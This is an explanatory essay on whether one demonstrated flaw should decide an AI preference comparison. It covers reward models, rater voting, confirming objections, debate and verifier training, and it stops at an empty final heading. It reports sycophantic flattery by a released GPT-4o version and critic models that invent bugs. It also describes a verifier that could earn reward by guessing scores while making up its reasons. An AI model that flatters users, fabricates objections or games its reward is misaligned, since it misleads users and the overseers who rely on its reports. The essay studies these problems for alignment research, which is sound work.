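# Should any demonstrated flaw decide a comparison between two AI responses, however minor it is?

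## How one shown error comes to decide a comparison

Developers train and test language models partly by comparing responses. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record, called a preference label, can be as simple as "A" or "B".

Suppose a user asks how to back up and restore a database. Response A is a complete guide in twelve steps, with a script to copy and the commands that restore the data. Response B is three general sentences, all correct: make backups regularly, keep a copy on another machine, and occasionally test that a backup restores. Most raters would choose A because the user could follow it, while B leaves them nearly all the work. Then someone proves that A contains a mistake. Should B now win, and does the answer depend on what the mistake was?

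### From a label to a model's behaviour

The labels matter because developers use them to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Last, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards the responses that scored well.

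Most reward models for this purpose rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains it through games between players: each player has a fixed ability, chance affects the result of any one game, and enough results allow an estimate of the abilities. In a reward model, responses take the place of players and scores take the place of abilities:

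P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C); a single number captures them; only the difference between two scores matters; and each comparison is independent of the others and of who did the rating. Real raters often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes preferences that run in a circle because a different quality matters most in each comparison. A rater might prefer A to B for completeness, B to C for accuracy, and C to A for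 brevity.

The assumption that a single number can score a response matters most for flaws, because completeness and correctness have to trade against each other on one scale and the label doesn't record why the winner was preferred. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. Training reduces the loss, −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). A label for A produces a loss of 0.13 and changes the scores little, while a label for B produces a loss of 2.13 and pushes on the scores about seven times as hard. A label that overturns an otherwise clear win therefore has one of the largest effects of any label in the data, and the effect is the same whether A lost over a typo or over a command that destroys data. With many labels, the reward model could still learn the difference if typos and destructive commands led to different verdicts, but it can't learn it from comparisons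 in which both always lose to a clean response.

Training makes a language model produce more of whatever scores well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The same post reports that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained with an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, this signal seems to have weakened the main one. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after release. This was OpenAI's early assessment and it named several possible causes, so the clicks alone may not be to blame. Still, a change in what earned reward had affected the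 model's general manner, and a rule about which response wins a comparison also changes what earns reward.

### Why a majority misses what one rater sees

When several raters label the same pair, developers usually train the reward model to predict the majority's label, and they drop or give less weight to the items on which raters disagree most, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Majority voting works well against random slips, because most raters still get the answer right, but it works less well against subtle errors, which most raters miss.

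If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a certain error in A, the chance that exactly three notice it is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Adding the chances for four and five gives a 5.8% chance that a majority notices. The chance that at least one rater notices is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. So in most cases at least one rater notices the error, but in about 91% of those cases the raters who missed it outvote those who noticed.

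Adding more raters makes the majority vote worse. With nine raters, at least one notices the error 86.6% of the time, but a majority notices it only 2.0% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the general result, a quantitative form of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

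In a comparison, however, raters who miss the error still vote for one of the responses. If they split evenly between A and B, each rater votes against the flawed response 60% of the time (the 20% who notice, plus half of the rest), and a majority of five does so 68% of the time. If everyone who misses the error prefers the flawed response, a majority of five votes against it only 5.8% of the time. We should expect this second result when the flawed response is long, detailed and otherwise better, as A is.

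The 20% figure is close to what Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured in *Beyond Majority Vote*, using chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their first annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. Adjudicators then reviewed the disputed passages, including many where only a language model had raised an objection. Of the errors in the resulting reference set, a single annotator had found 21% when medical experts adjudicated and 20% when fact-checkers did. Many of the missed errors were serious, with 35% of the medical experts' initial judgements rating the error as major. The exact number should be treated with some caution because two fact-checkers reviewing the same passage disagreed a third of the time, so some of the "missed" errors are debatable.

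Code reviewers miss errors too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors at OpenAI look for subtle bugs that other contractors had planted. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. Language models trained to write critiques caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did. The same models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Those models are now obsolete, but people have presumably not become much better at finding planted bugs.

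The weakest part of the five-rater calculation is its assumption that raters notice errors independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families as judges on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models made so many of the same mistakes on the same items that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. If all five raters always miss the same errors, they amount to one rater, and the chance that a majority notices (5.8%) and the chance that at least one does (67.2%) both become 20%. With two independent raters, the chance that at least one notices is 36%. The gap between what somebody on the panel knows and what the vote records is therefore real, but it may be much smaller than it would be with five independent raters, especially when the raters are all language models.

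### Letting one objection decide

If only one rater in five knows about an error, the obvious remedy is to stop deciding by majority vote. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a mild form of this with 14 language models, which judged whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", under which any four judges could reject an item, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed feedback that people had already checked to find that four was the right number.

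Raters also report errors that do not exist, and a four-vote veto guards against this better than a single-rater veto does. If each of five raters raises a false objection one time in ten, the chance of at least one false objection is 41%, so letting any one rater veto a response would reject many sound ones. McAleese and colleagues reported that their critics invented bugs as well as finding real ones.

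Under the proposal, one objection decides the comparison only if the objector demonstrates the flaw in a way others can check, for example by pointing to an input that makes the program fail, a source that contradicts the claim, or a step in the argument that does not follow. A rater who would have missed the bug can still see the program crash. The four raters who saw nothing wrong then no longer outvote the one who did, because failing to notice a flaw is not evidence that the response is sound.

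### Containing an error and being worse

Demonstrating a flaw shows that a response contains an error, whereas a preference label records that one response is worse than another. The proposal is easy to state in a way that conflates these claims, by saying that the response loses because the flaw is real. The veto used by Jain and colleagues didn't require anyone to infer that a response was worse because it contained an error, since their judges only had to decide whether a single piece of feedback was valid. A comparison does require that inference, and the dispute about minor flaws is about whether it is justified.

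McAleese and colleagues encountered the same gap when they asked contractors to rate critiques of code. They imagine two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other raises two minor quibbles and contains no explicit error. The first is arguably more useful. They therefore had contractors score several qualities separately, including whether the critique caught the known bug and whether it made one up, and also give an overall rating.

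Errors are so common in ordinary chatbot answers that the mere presence of one is a poor way to tell good answers from bad. Most of the medical answers that Cecil and Freedman studied had an error in at least one passage, and so did most of the longer answers that annotators had given the highest possible rating for accuracy. Annotators gave such high ratings partly because they missed errors. Among short answers with an error in every passage, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate", and the annotators can hardly have considered all those errors and judged them trivial. But even a rater who caught every error would find at least one in most answers, and would need some further basis for ranking them.

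One obvious way to compare flawed responses is by the size of their errors. Cecil and Freedman also rechecked MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and found errors that its annotators had not marked. Some concerned the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb. Another concerned how much bleeding is normal after the test. All of these are factual errors, but the researchers thought only the one about bleeding was likely to harm anyone.

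The database guide allows the same contrast with everything else held fixed. Suppose that response A contains exactly one of these flaws:

- a typo in a comment in the script, which the computer skips when it runs the script;
- the wrong release year for the database software, in a sentence of background;
- a backup script that fails when a path contains a space, so that it works for a folder named "backups" and breaks for one named "My Backups";
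- a restore command that overwrites the live database, so that a user who only wanted to try out last week's backup loses everything entered since.

All four versions of A contain an error, and an objector can demonstrate each error by pointing at the misspelt word, citing the release notes, or running the commands on a test machine. Response B has no demonstrable flaw, partly because it makes so few specific claims. Few people would say that the typo makes A's twelve usable steps worse than B's three general sentences, but few would recommend the version of A that destroys the user's data.

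The candidate rules for labeling such cases differ in how they treat a flaw's severity, meaning how much it damages what the response is for. Under an any-flaw rule, a response with a demonstrated flaw loses to one without, however minor the flaw. Under a threshold rule, a demonstrated flaw decides the comparison only if its severity reaches a stated level. Otherwise, raters compare the responses as they would without the rule. Under a weighted rule, raters deduct points for each flaw according to its severity and weigh the deductions against the response's merits.

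Under the any-flaw rule, B wins all four times. Under a threshold rule with a sensible cut-off, A still wins despite the typo or the wrong year, but loses because of the overwritten database. A weighted rule can produce the same verdicts if the penalty for wiping out a live database is too large for eleven good steps to outweigh. People who agree about those three cases may disagree about the script that breaks on a space, since it will work for most users and fail for some. Anyone applying a threshold or a weight has to decide how bad that is. A large part of the any-flaw rule's appeal is that it doesn't require this decision.

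## The arguments for and against letting any flaw decide

The best argument for the any-flaw rule starts from the fact that raters can confirm a flaw more easily than they can agree on how bad it is. Anyone can run the backup script and see that it breaks on a space, but raters could argue for a long time about how much that matters.

### Existence is easier to check than severity

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine two AI systems, a coder and a reviewer, disputing a code change too long for a human judge to review in full. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a library call. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version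 from the one documented. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

Disputes about severity rarely narrow like this. How much a bug matters depends on how many users would run into it, how much it would harm them, and how much they gain from the rest of the response. Raters who weigh all this are also easier to sway, since an objector who writes well can make a cosmetic bug sound serious. Under the any-flaw rule, the objector gains nothing by exaggerating, because minor and serious flaws count the same.

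Ordinary comparisons leave a lot to taste. The judge's instructions in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without weighting them. Two careful judges could follow these instructions and still disagree about the database guide. Under the any-flaw rule, they would agree once someone demonstrated a flaw in it.

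In the version with the typo, both raters would choose B, which is the wrong answer. Agreement between raters is useful because it suggests that they are noticing something real about the responses. A rule that fixes the verdict in advance produces agreement without that evidence, just as a rule that the shorter response always wins would.

The rule doesn't get rid of taste either. Response B never explains how to restore a database, although the user asked. If that omission counts as a flaw, both responses are flawed and the rule doesn't settle the comparison. If it doesn't count, B wins. Someone has to decide which omissions count, which takes much the same judgement about what matters to the user as grading severity does.

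### Pressure to remove every error

The second argument is that if any demonstrated error makes a response lose the comparison, training on these comparisons discourages all of a model's errors, including those a lenient grader would have excused.

Suppose that 30% of a model's database guides contain a typo and 1% contain a restore command that destroys data, independently. Each guide is compared with a vague but error-free response, and objectors find every flaw. Under the any-flaw rule, the guides win 69.3% of their comparisons (0.7 × 0.99). Training that removed every typo would raise this to 99%, while training that removed every destructive command would raise it to only 70%. The model's win rate therefore rises about 42 times as much from removing typos as from removing destructive commands. Under a threshold rule that ignored typos, the guides would win 99% of the time, and every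 loss would come from a destructive command.

A defender of this rule could reply that typos are easy to fix, so the model would soon stop making them and the remaining losses would come from serious errors. This is plausible for typos, but a model that writes twelve detailed steps will keep making other minor errors, such as wrong dates in background sentences, slightly loose definitions and missed edge cases that almost nobody meets. The model could also reduce its errors by claiming less, so the rule favours short and hedged answers.

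### Small errors as signs of larger ones

A typo in the database guide could suggest that its author was also careless with the commands, just as a misspelt name in a contract may make a reader wonder whether the figures are right. It takes some arithmetic to tell whether this justifies deciding the comparison on the typo.

Let m be the amount by which A is better than B if A contains no serious flaw, L the amount of value A loses if it does contain one, and p the probability that it does. Assume that B is too vague to contain a serious flaw. Then A is the better choice as long as p × L is less than m. If L is ten times m, A should win whenever p is below 10%. Now suppose that serious flaws occur in 4% of guides without typos and 8% of guides with them. A typo doubles the risk, but A should still win because 8% is below 10%. The typo should change the verdict only if it raises the risk past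 the break-even point.

Even then, a small error should decide the comparison only if the rater has no better way to check for large ones. A rater who can run the restore command on a test machine should treat the typo as a reason to run it, and judge by the result. The link between small and large errors would also have to hold among responses of similar length, because long responses have more room for both.

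The link between typos and careless commands would also have to survive training. Once typos lose comparisons, the model learns to avoid typos, but it doesn't learn to write better restore commands. Clean spelling then becomes weaker evidence of careful commands. This argument is a decent reason to check a response with a small error more closely, but a poor reason to reject it immediately.

### What a win would come to mean

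*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model's score represents whatever aspects of a response the raters judge by. If raters use the any-flaw rule, the score becomes partly an estimate of whether an objector could find something wrong. Developers might well want that estimate, but they would be training a model on it as though it measured which response is better.

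OpenAI faced this conflict when it wrote instructions for its raters, which appear in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks. But the more helpful response should win if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The guide with the typo seems to meet all three conditions, while the guide that overwrites the live database clearly fails the second. The instructions are old and come from one company, but they show that a rating policy can put truth first without letting every untruth decide the comparison.

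*TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses a looser accuracy-first rule to compare answers about videos. Its prompt makes factual accuracy and the absence of invented details the primary criteria, but lets the judge decide how much more they count than the other criteria.

The rule for deciding a comparison also affects which flaws objectors look for. Checking the guide's spelling takes a minute, while testing its restore command takes a spare machine, a copy of a database and perhaps an hour. If either kind of flaw is enough to win, an objector who is paid for winning will check the spelling first and stop at the first mistake. A is then labeled the loser, but nobody finds out that its restore command destroys data. An any-flaw rule could therefore leave more of the serious errors undiscovered than a rule that ignores typos.

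*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. It discusses a related problem. If payoffs depend only on winning, a debater who is behind has a reason to take risks, which might mean searching for a subtle point that proves important or trying to mislead. The paper suggests that the judge award a graded score instead. Similarly, giving more severe objections higher scores would give someone a reason to spend the hour testing the restore command.

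### When no benefit can offset a flaw

Economists call a preference lexicographic when it works like the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of the first letters, and later letters matter only when the first ones are the same. Under the any-flaw rule, whether a response has a demonstrated flaw comes first, and everything else about the response can only break ties.

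If any flaw decides, a flawless version of the guide beats B, but B beats a copy of that guide with one misspelt word in a comment. B's three sentences therefore rank between two guides that differ by a single letter. B would still beat the copy if the copy gained another twenty excellent steps, or if B were cut down to "Make backups".

The same preference can be written as a score. If raters grade each response's merits from 0 to 10, the any-flaw rule amounts to subtracting 11 points from every response with a demonstrated flaw. It is a weighted rule that gives all flaws the same penalty, which is larger than the highest possible merit score.

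Would anyone accept this in the four versions of the database guide? It helps to ask what the user would have to do next.

- **The typo.** The user can ignore it or correct it in seconds, whereas turning B into a usable guide could take hours. Choosing B would be absurd.
- **The wrong release year.** The answer is the same, unless the user had asked for the year.
- **The space in the path.** The user has a script that works for most folders, and can rename the others once they know about the bug. If the script fails without an error message, though, they may believe in backups that don't exist, and some people would then reasonably prefer B.
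- **The overwritten database.** Here it does sound right that no number of good steps could make up for the flaw.

So the lexicographic preference looks acceptable in one version and arguable in another, in both cases because the user might lose data. Someone who accepts it only for losses of that size holds a threshold rule.

Some researchers build training data with lexicographic rules, which compare answers on one criterion at a time, in a fixed order, and let the first difference decide. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using passages supplied with each question. Another model graded the answers. When the passages contained the information needed, the researchers compared two answers first on whether they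 attempted the question, then on whether the passages supported them, then on whether the conclusion was correct, and last on completeness. An unsupported secondary claim was enough to lower the grade for support, so an answer with the right conclusion and one unsupported aside would lose to a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion.

Someone who needed legal advice would probably want the opposite verdict. The order makes more sense given the aim of training reward models to check whether answers stick to their sources. The researchers acknowledge that other rules could balance the trade-offs differently.

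A simulation gives some idea of what a reward model might learn from labels decided by a single flaw. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who cared about five features of a decision to different degrees. When a comparison left these people torn or indifferent, they chose by their most important decisive feature. The learning algorithm assumed, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that they were weighing all five. In 38 of 40 runs, it overestimated the weight of the person's top priority, by an average of 0.13 on a scale where all the weights summed to 1.

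The resulting choices were mostly fine, losing on average 1.1% of the gap between the best and worst options. In the worst case, the loss was 17% of the largest gap available. The simulation used candidates described by numbers, so the exact figures don't carry over to written responses. The any-flaw rule could plausibly distort choices more, because it applies the lexicographic shortcut even when one response is obviously better, while the simulated people used it only when they couldn't decide.

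### The argument from debate

A single failed step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and some proposals for AI debate work on a similar principle. Irving and colleagues state that a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent has given several. If one argument turns out to be misleading, the judge shouldn't be persuaded by another that sounded convincing. This seems to strongly support the any-flaw rule.

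The principle is meant to keep debates short. In one example, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to a limit so large that no judge could count them. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and her opponent Bob picks it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. An error there defeats Alice's total because the total depends on every count below it.

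Many arguments instead combine several pieces of weak evidence, and Irving and colleagues call the principle "subtle" for these. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. Even in an ordinary debate, the judge must decide who gave the most true and useful information, and B gives very little of that.

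Seven years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the distinction precise. In their protocol, one system breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. An honest argument is guaranteed to succeed only if it is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

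P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how fragile the argument is.

One example is a claim that most studies support a certain drug, where 40 of 60 studies find that it works. The majority survives if fewer than ten of those 40 are wrong, but ten errors would split the studies evenly. If someone picked the ten at random, each of the 40 would have a 25% chance of being wrong, while the claim would be false every time. The claim's risk would then be four times each study's risk. This is the worst possible ratio, so ρ is 4.

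A twelve-step proof that needs every step has a ρ of 12. If each item has a 1% chance of error, the proof could fail up to 12% of the time. The claim about the drug could fail at most 4% of the time, even though it rests on 60 studies, because one bad study would leave its conclusion standing.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected the definition. The flaw was serious because the theorem depended on that definition, whereas a misspelling in the acknowledgements would have been minor.

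Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments, those for which the debater can find only an unstable form, and regard this as erring on the side of safety. A defender of the any-flaw rule might say the same about rejecting good responses over typos. But a debate can end with its claim unproved, whereas rejecting A in a comparison trains the reward model to score B higher, even if B is nearly useless.

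The test that carries over from debate is whether the conclusion, or the user's goal, depends on the part that failed. A user restoring a database needs a correct restore command, but a misspelled comment or the wrong release year for the software won't stop the restore.

### Recording two labels

Much of the trouble comes from using one label for both correctness and overall quality. Raters could instead judge the two separately, which would let them record an error without calling the worse response better. For the guide with the typo, they would mark B as more correct and A as better overall. For the guide that overwrites the database, they would mark B as both.

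Some projects already collect more than a single verdict from raters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the responses. Judging each response on its own also provides information that a comparison can't, because B can beat a flawed guide without being any good.

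Separate labels also let developers change their priorities later without asking anyone to read the responses again. OpenAI's raters put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A combined label made under one priority is hard to convert to the other. Developers could likewise recombine the four grades that Franzone and colleagues collected, putting correctness ahead of support.

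Disagreement between the two labels is also informative. Flanigan and Si argue that a forced choice hides whether someone was confident, indifferent or torn. In interview data they examined, 18 of 20 participants showed some sign of indecision on at least one of three comparisons. In their simulations, the algorithm often learned people's priorities considerably faster when those people could report indecision.

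The difficulty returns when training needs a single number. Developers could train one reward model on each label and add the scores:

combined score = overall score + λ × correctness score

Suppose response A leads response B by two points on the overall score and trails by one on correctness. If λ is the weight on correctness, A wins when λ is below 2 and B wins when it is above 2. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much correctness counts, the decision the any-flaw rule was supposed to avoid. Developers could also drop every pair whose labels disagree, but those are the pairs that show how people trade a flaw against a benefit.

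Adding the scores also loses information. A useful guide with an error and a vague answer without one can get the same total, so the language model being trained receives the same signal for both. If the correctness label records only that a flaw exists, the typo lowers A's correctness score as much as the overwritten database does. The overall label can still distinguish the two flaws if the raters who gave it knew what the restore command would do.

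## Confirming that a flaw is real before it may decide

All four flaws in the database guide were real, but objectors also make mistakes. One might claim that A's restore command overwrites the live database, when it actually loads last week's backup into a separate copy. In a majority vote, this mistake would change one vote, but if a single objection decides, it would make A lose to a response of three vague sentences.

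Adding checkers makes a false objection more likely. Suppose eight checkers examine a flawless response, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false objection. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁸, or 66.3%, so the panel rejects 33.7% of flawless responses. With sixteen checkers, it rejects 56%.

Now suppose someone tests each objection before it counts, for instance by running the restore command on a spare machine. If one false objection in ten passes the test, each checker's chance of causing a clean response to be rejected falls from 5% to 0.5%. The panel then rejects 1 − 0.995⁸, or 3.9%, of clean responses.

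The confirmation step will also throw out some correct objections. Suppose each checker has a 20% chance of noticing a certain real flaw, and the step passes nine out of ten correct objections. The panel then catches the flaw 79.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% without confirmation. The step lowers detection by less than four percentage points and removes almost nine tenths of the panel's false rejections, which is a very good tradeoff if the assumptions hold.

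### How often objections are wrong

Those rates are hypothetical, but Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often one AI checker was wrong. One language model answered 160 questions about European cardiology guidelines, and a second checked the claims in its answers against guideline passages. The researchers audited all 606 of the checker's first-round objections by hand, and a doctor confirmed the ones they had classed as real errors.

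Only 284 of the objections pointed to real errors, and another 235 were the checker's own mistakes, so anyone who trusted the objections would have counted about twice as many errors as there were. The checker was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

The remaining 87 objections came from disagreements between sources or between versions of a guideline. The database guide could easily have the same problem, because a restore command can be right for one version of the software and wrong for the next. Two people who check an objection against different manuals will reach different verdicts, so the rule has to state which version or source counts.

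Aksu gives a formula for how much a check adds. When a claim passes, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

(share of true claims that pass) / (share of false claims that pass)

If we count the 87 disagreements as unfounded, 284 of the cardiology objections were real and 322 were unfounded, so 47% were real. A check that passes 90% of real objections and 10% of unfounded ones would multiply the ratio of real to unfounded objections by nine, making 89% of the surviving objections real. A second check of the same quality would raise this to almost 99%, but the two checks together would discard 19% of the real objections.

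It seems better to collect objections from many checkers and test them than to use fewer checkers and trust what they find. Using fewer checkers reduces false objections, but it can also miss more true errors. In the cardiology results, a single run of the system caught between 36% and 41% of the true errors, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%.

McAleese and colleagues found something similar when they ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic's objections were well worth reading, but about three quarters of them weren't confirmed as substantial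 problems.

### When the confirmer makes the same mistake

The 3.9% figure assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently. If all eight always raised the same false objections, they would amount to one checker and reject only 5% of clean responses even without confirmation.

The figure is also correct only if the confirmation step spots the false objections that checkers actually raise at least as well as it spots false objections in general. This is the more dangerous assumption. A confirmer that is a similar model to the objector may misread the restore command in the same way. If it therefore lets through half of the false objections instead of a tenth, the panel rejects 18.3% of clean responses, and the developers may not realise anything is wrong because every objection has passed a check.

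Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A panel like that could unanimously confirm a false objection. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that the votes of ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Pairs of judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model to confirm a flaw therefore reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

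An external test is a better way to confirm a flaw because it can't misread the response the way a model can. For example, a trial on a test machine shows whether the live data is lost. *RLAC* (2025) uses external checks in training. A critic model identifies a requirement that a response probably fails, and an external tool checks whether it does, for instance by running code on a test case the critic generated. Only the tool's result sets the reward, so a criticism can't lower it just by sounding convincing.

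Many objections can't be tested mechanically. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to judge a critique with obscure claims. This is one reason the burden of proof should stay with the objector. If nobody can confirm the objection, the raters compare the responses as they would have without it.

### What happens when objecting pays

Rewarding objections makes false ones more common. An objector who gains when a response loses, and faces no penalty when an objection fails, should report every doubt. A long list is more likely to include a real flaw, but it will also include more invented errors and more of what OpenAI calls "nitpicks", small complaints that are unhelpful. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Training reduced the rate of nitpicks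 and invented bugs compared with ChatGPT, but the rate stayed "quite high". In *Critique-RL* (2025), rewarding a critic for getting another model to correct its wrong answers made the critic more aggressive, which increased the risk that the other model would change right answers to wrong ones. The verifier in *Critique to Verify* (2025) drifted towards labelling every answer false when its training data was unbalanced. A confirmation step removes the incentive to invent flaws, but it doesn't filter out nitpicks such as typos, because they are real flaws.

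OpenAI has since built an automated reviewer for AI-written code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a response to the growing volume of code that people can't review thoroughly. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software vendor's summary of that work, OpenAI let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, so that developers would keep trusting it. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That figure doesn't measure how many comments were right, since people also ignore correct comments about trivial things. But a programmer can ignore a bad comment, whereas an objection that decides a comparison goes straight into the training data.

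### Labeling proofs with confirmed objections

One of the most complete procedures for confirming objections comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs. They needed to label many new proofs without asking experts to grade each one. A label is one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
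- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal logical error or a critical gap.

The automatic labeling then goes as follows.

1. A verifier model writes n independent analyses of the proof. Each lists any problems and gives a score.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, a model writes m assessments of whether the problem is real. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm it.
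3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If none of the analyses has identified a legitimate problem, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a human expert.

Suppose, for illustration, that n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. A proof about all whole numbers omits the case of zero, which would take one extra line to cover. Five analyses find no flaw and give the proof a 1. The other three point out the missing case and give it 0.5, and most of the assessments of each of these three confirm it. Because 0.5 is the lowest score and three valid analyses support it, the proof gets 0.5, even though more analyses gave it a 1.

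One of those five could instead give the proof a 0, claiming that the central step assumes what the proof is supposed to show. If only one of the five assessments agrees, the lowest score is 0, but no valid analysis supports it, so the proof can't receive a 0. It can't receive a 1 either, because the missing case is real. The researchers therefore send the proof to a human expert or discard it.

If the failed claim about the central step had been the only objection, the proof would have received a 1. An unconfirmed claim of a fatal flaw can therefore take up some of an expert's time, but it can't decide the label.

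In this procedure, a few confirmed objections establish that a flaw exists, and its severity sets the label. The proof with the missing case gets 0.5, while a proof that actually assumed its own conclusion would get 0. Under an any-flaw rule, both would count as flawed, and confirming the flaws would not distinguish them.

Requiring a second valid analysis also protects sound proofs. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each of eight analyses has a 0.5% chance of raising a false objection that survives confirmation. If one valid analysis were enough, the procedure would wrongly mark down 3.9% of sound proofs. Requiring two reduces this to at most 0.07%, and nearly all the other cases are sent to an expert or discarded. This again assumes that the analyses are independent, which is doubtful when the same model writes all eight.

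### Training the verifier not to invent problems

At first, DeepSeek trained the verifier only to predict the score that experts had given. The reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

An expert might give a proof 0.5 because it misses a case. A verifier that also gave it 0.5, but for a sign error that didn't exist, would get the full reward of 1, so it could learn to guess scores well and make up the reasons.

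Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the problems it reports are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the problems are real but the score doesn't fit them, so the meta-verifier checks both whether the problems are real and how serious they are. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a correct score earned nothing if all the reported problems were imaginary.

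On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ones, so part of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues also report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figure. They relied on these labels instead of human ones in the last two rounds of training, so they presumably discarded the unresolved proofs.

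*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a firmer reference: errors marked by experts. When it trains a verifier, a model compares the errors the verifier claims with those the experts marked in the same proof, whether fatal or recoverable. This comparison is harder to fool, but it only works for proofs that an expert has already read.

It also checks whether the verifier found all the errors that matter, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks only the errors that an analysis reports. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof is obviously broken. Confirmation can remove false objections but can't supply real ones, so the labeling procedure starts with many analyses.

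### Rejecting a proof on any checker's word

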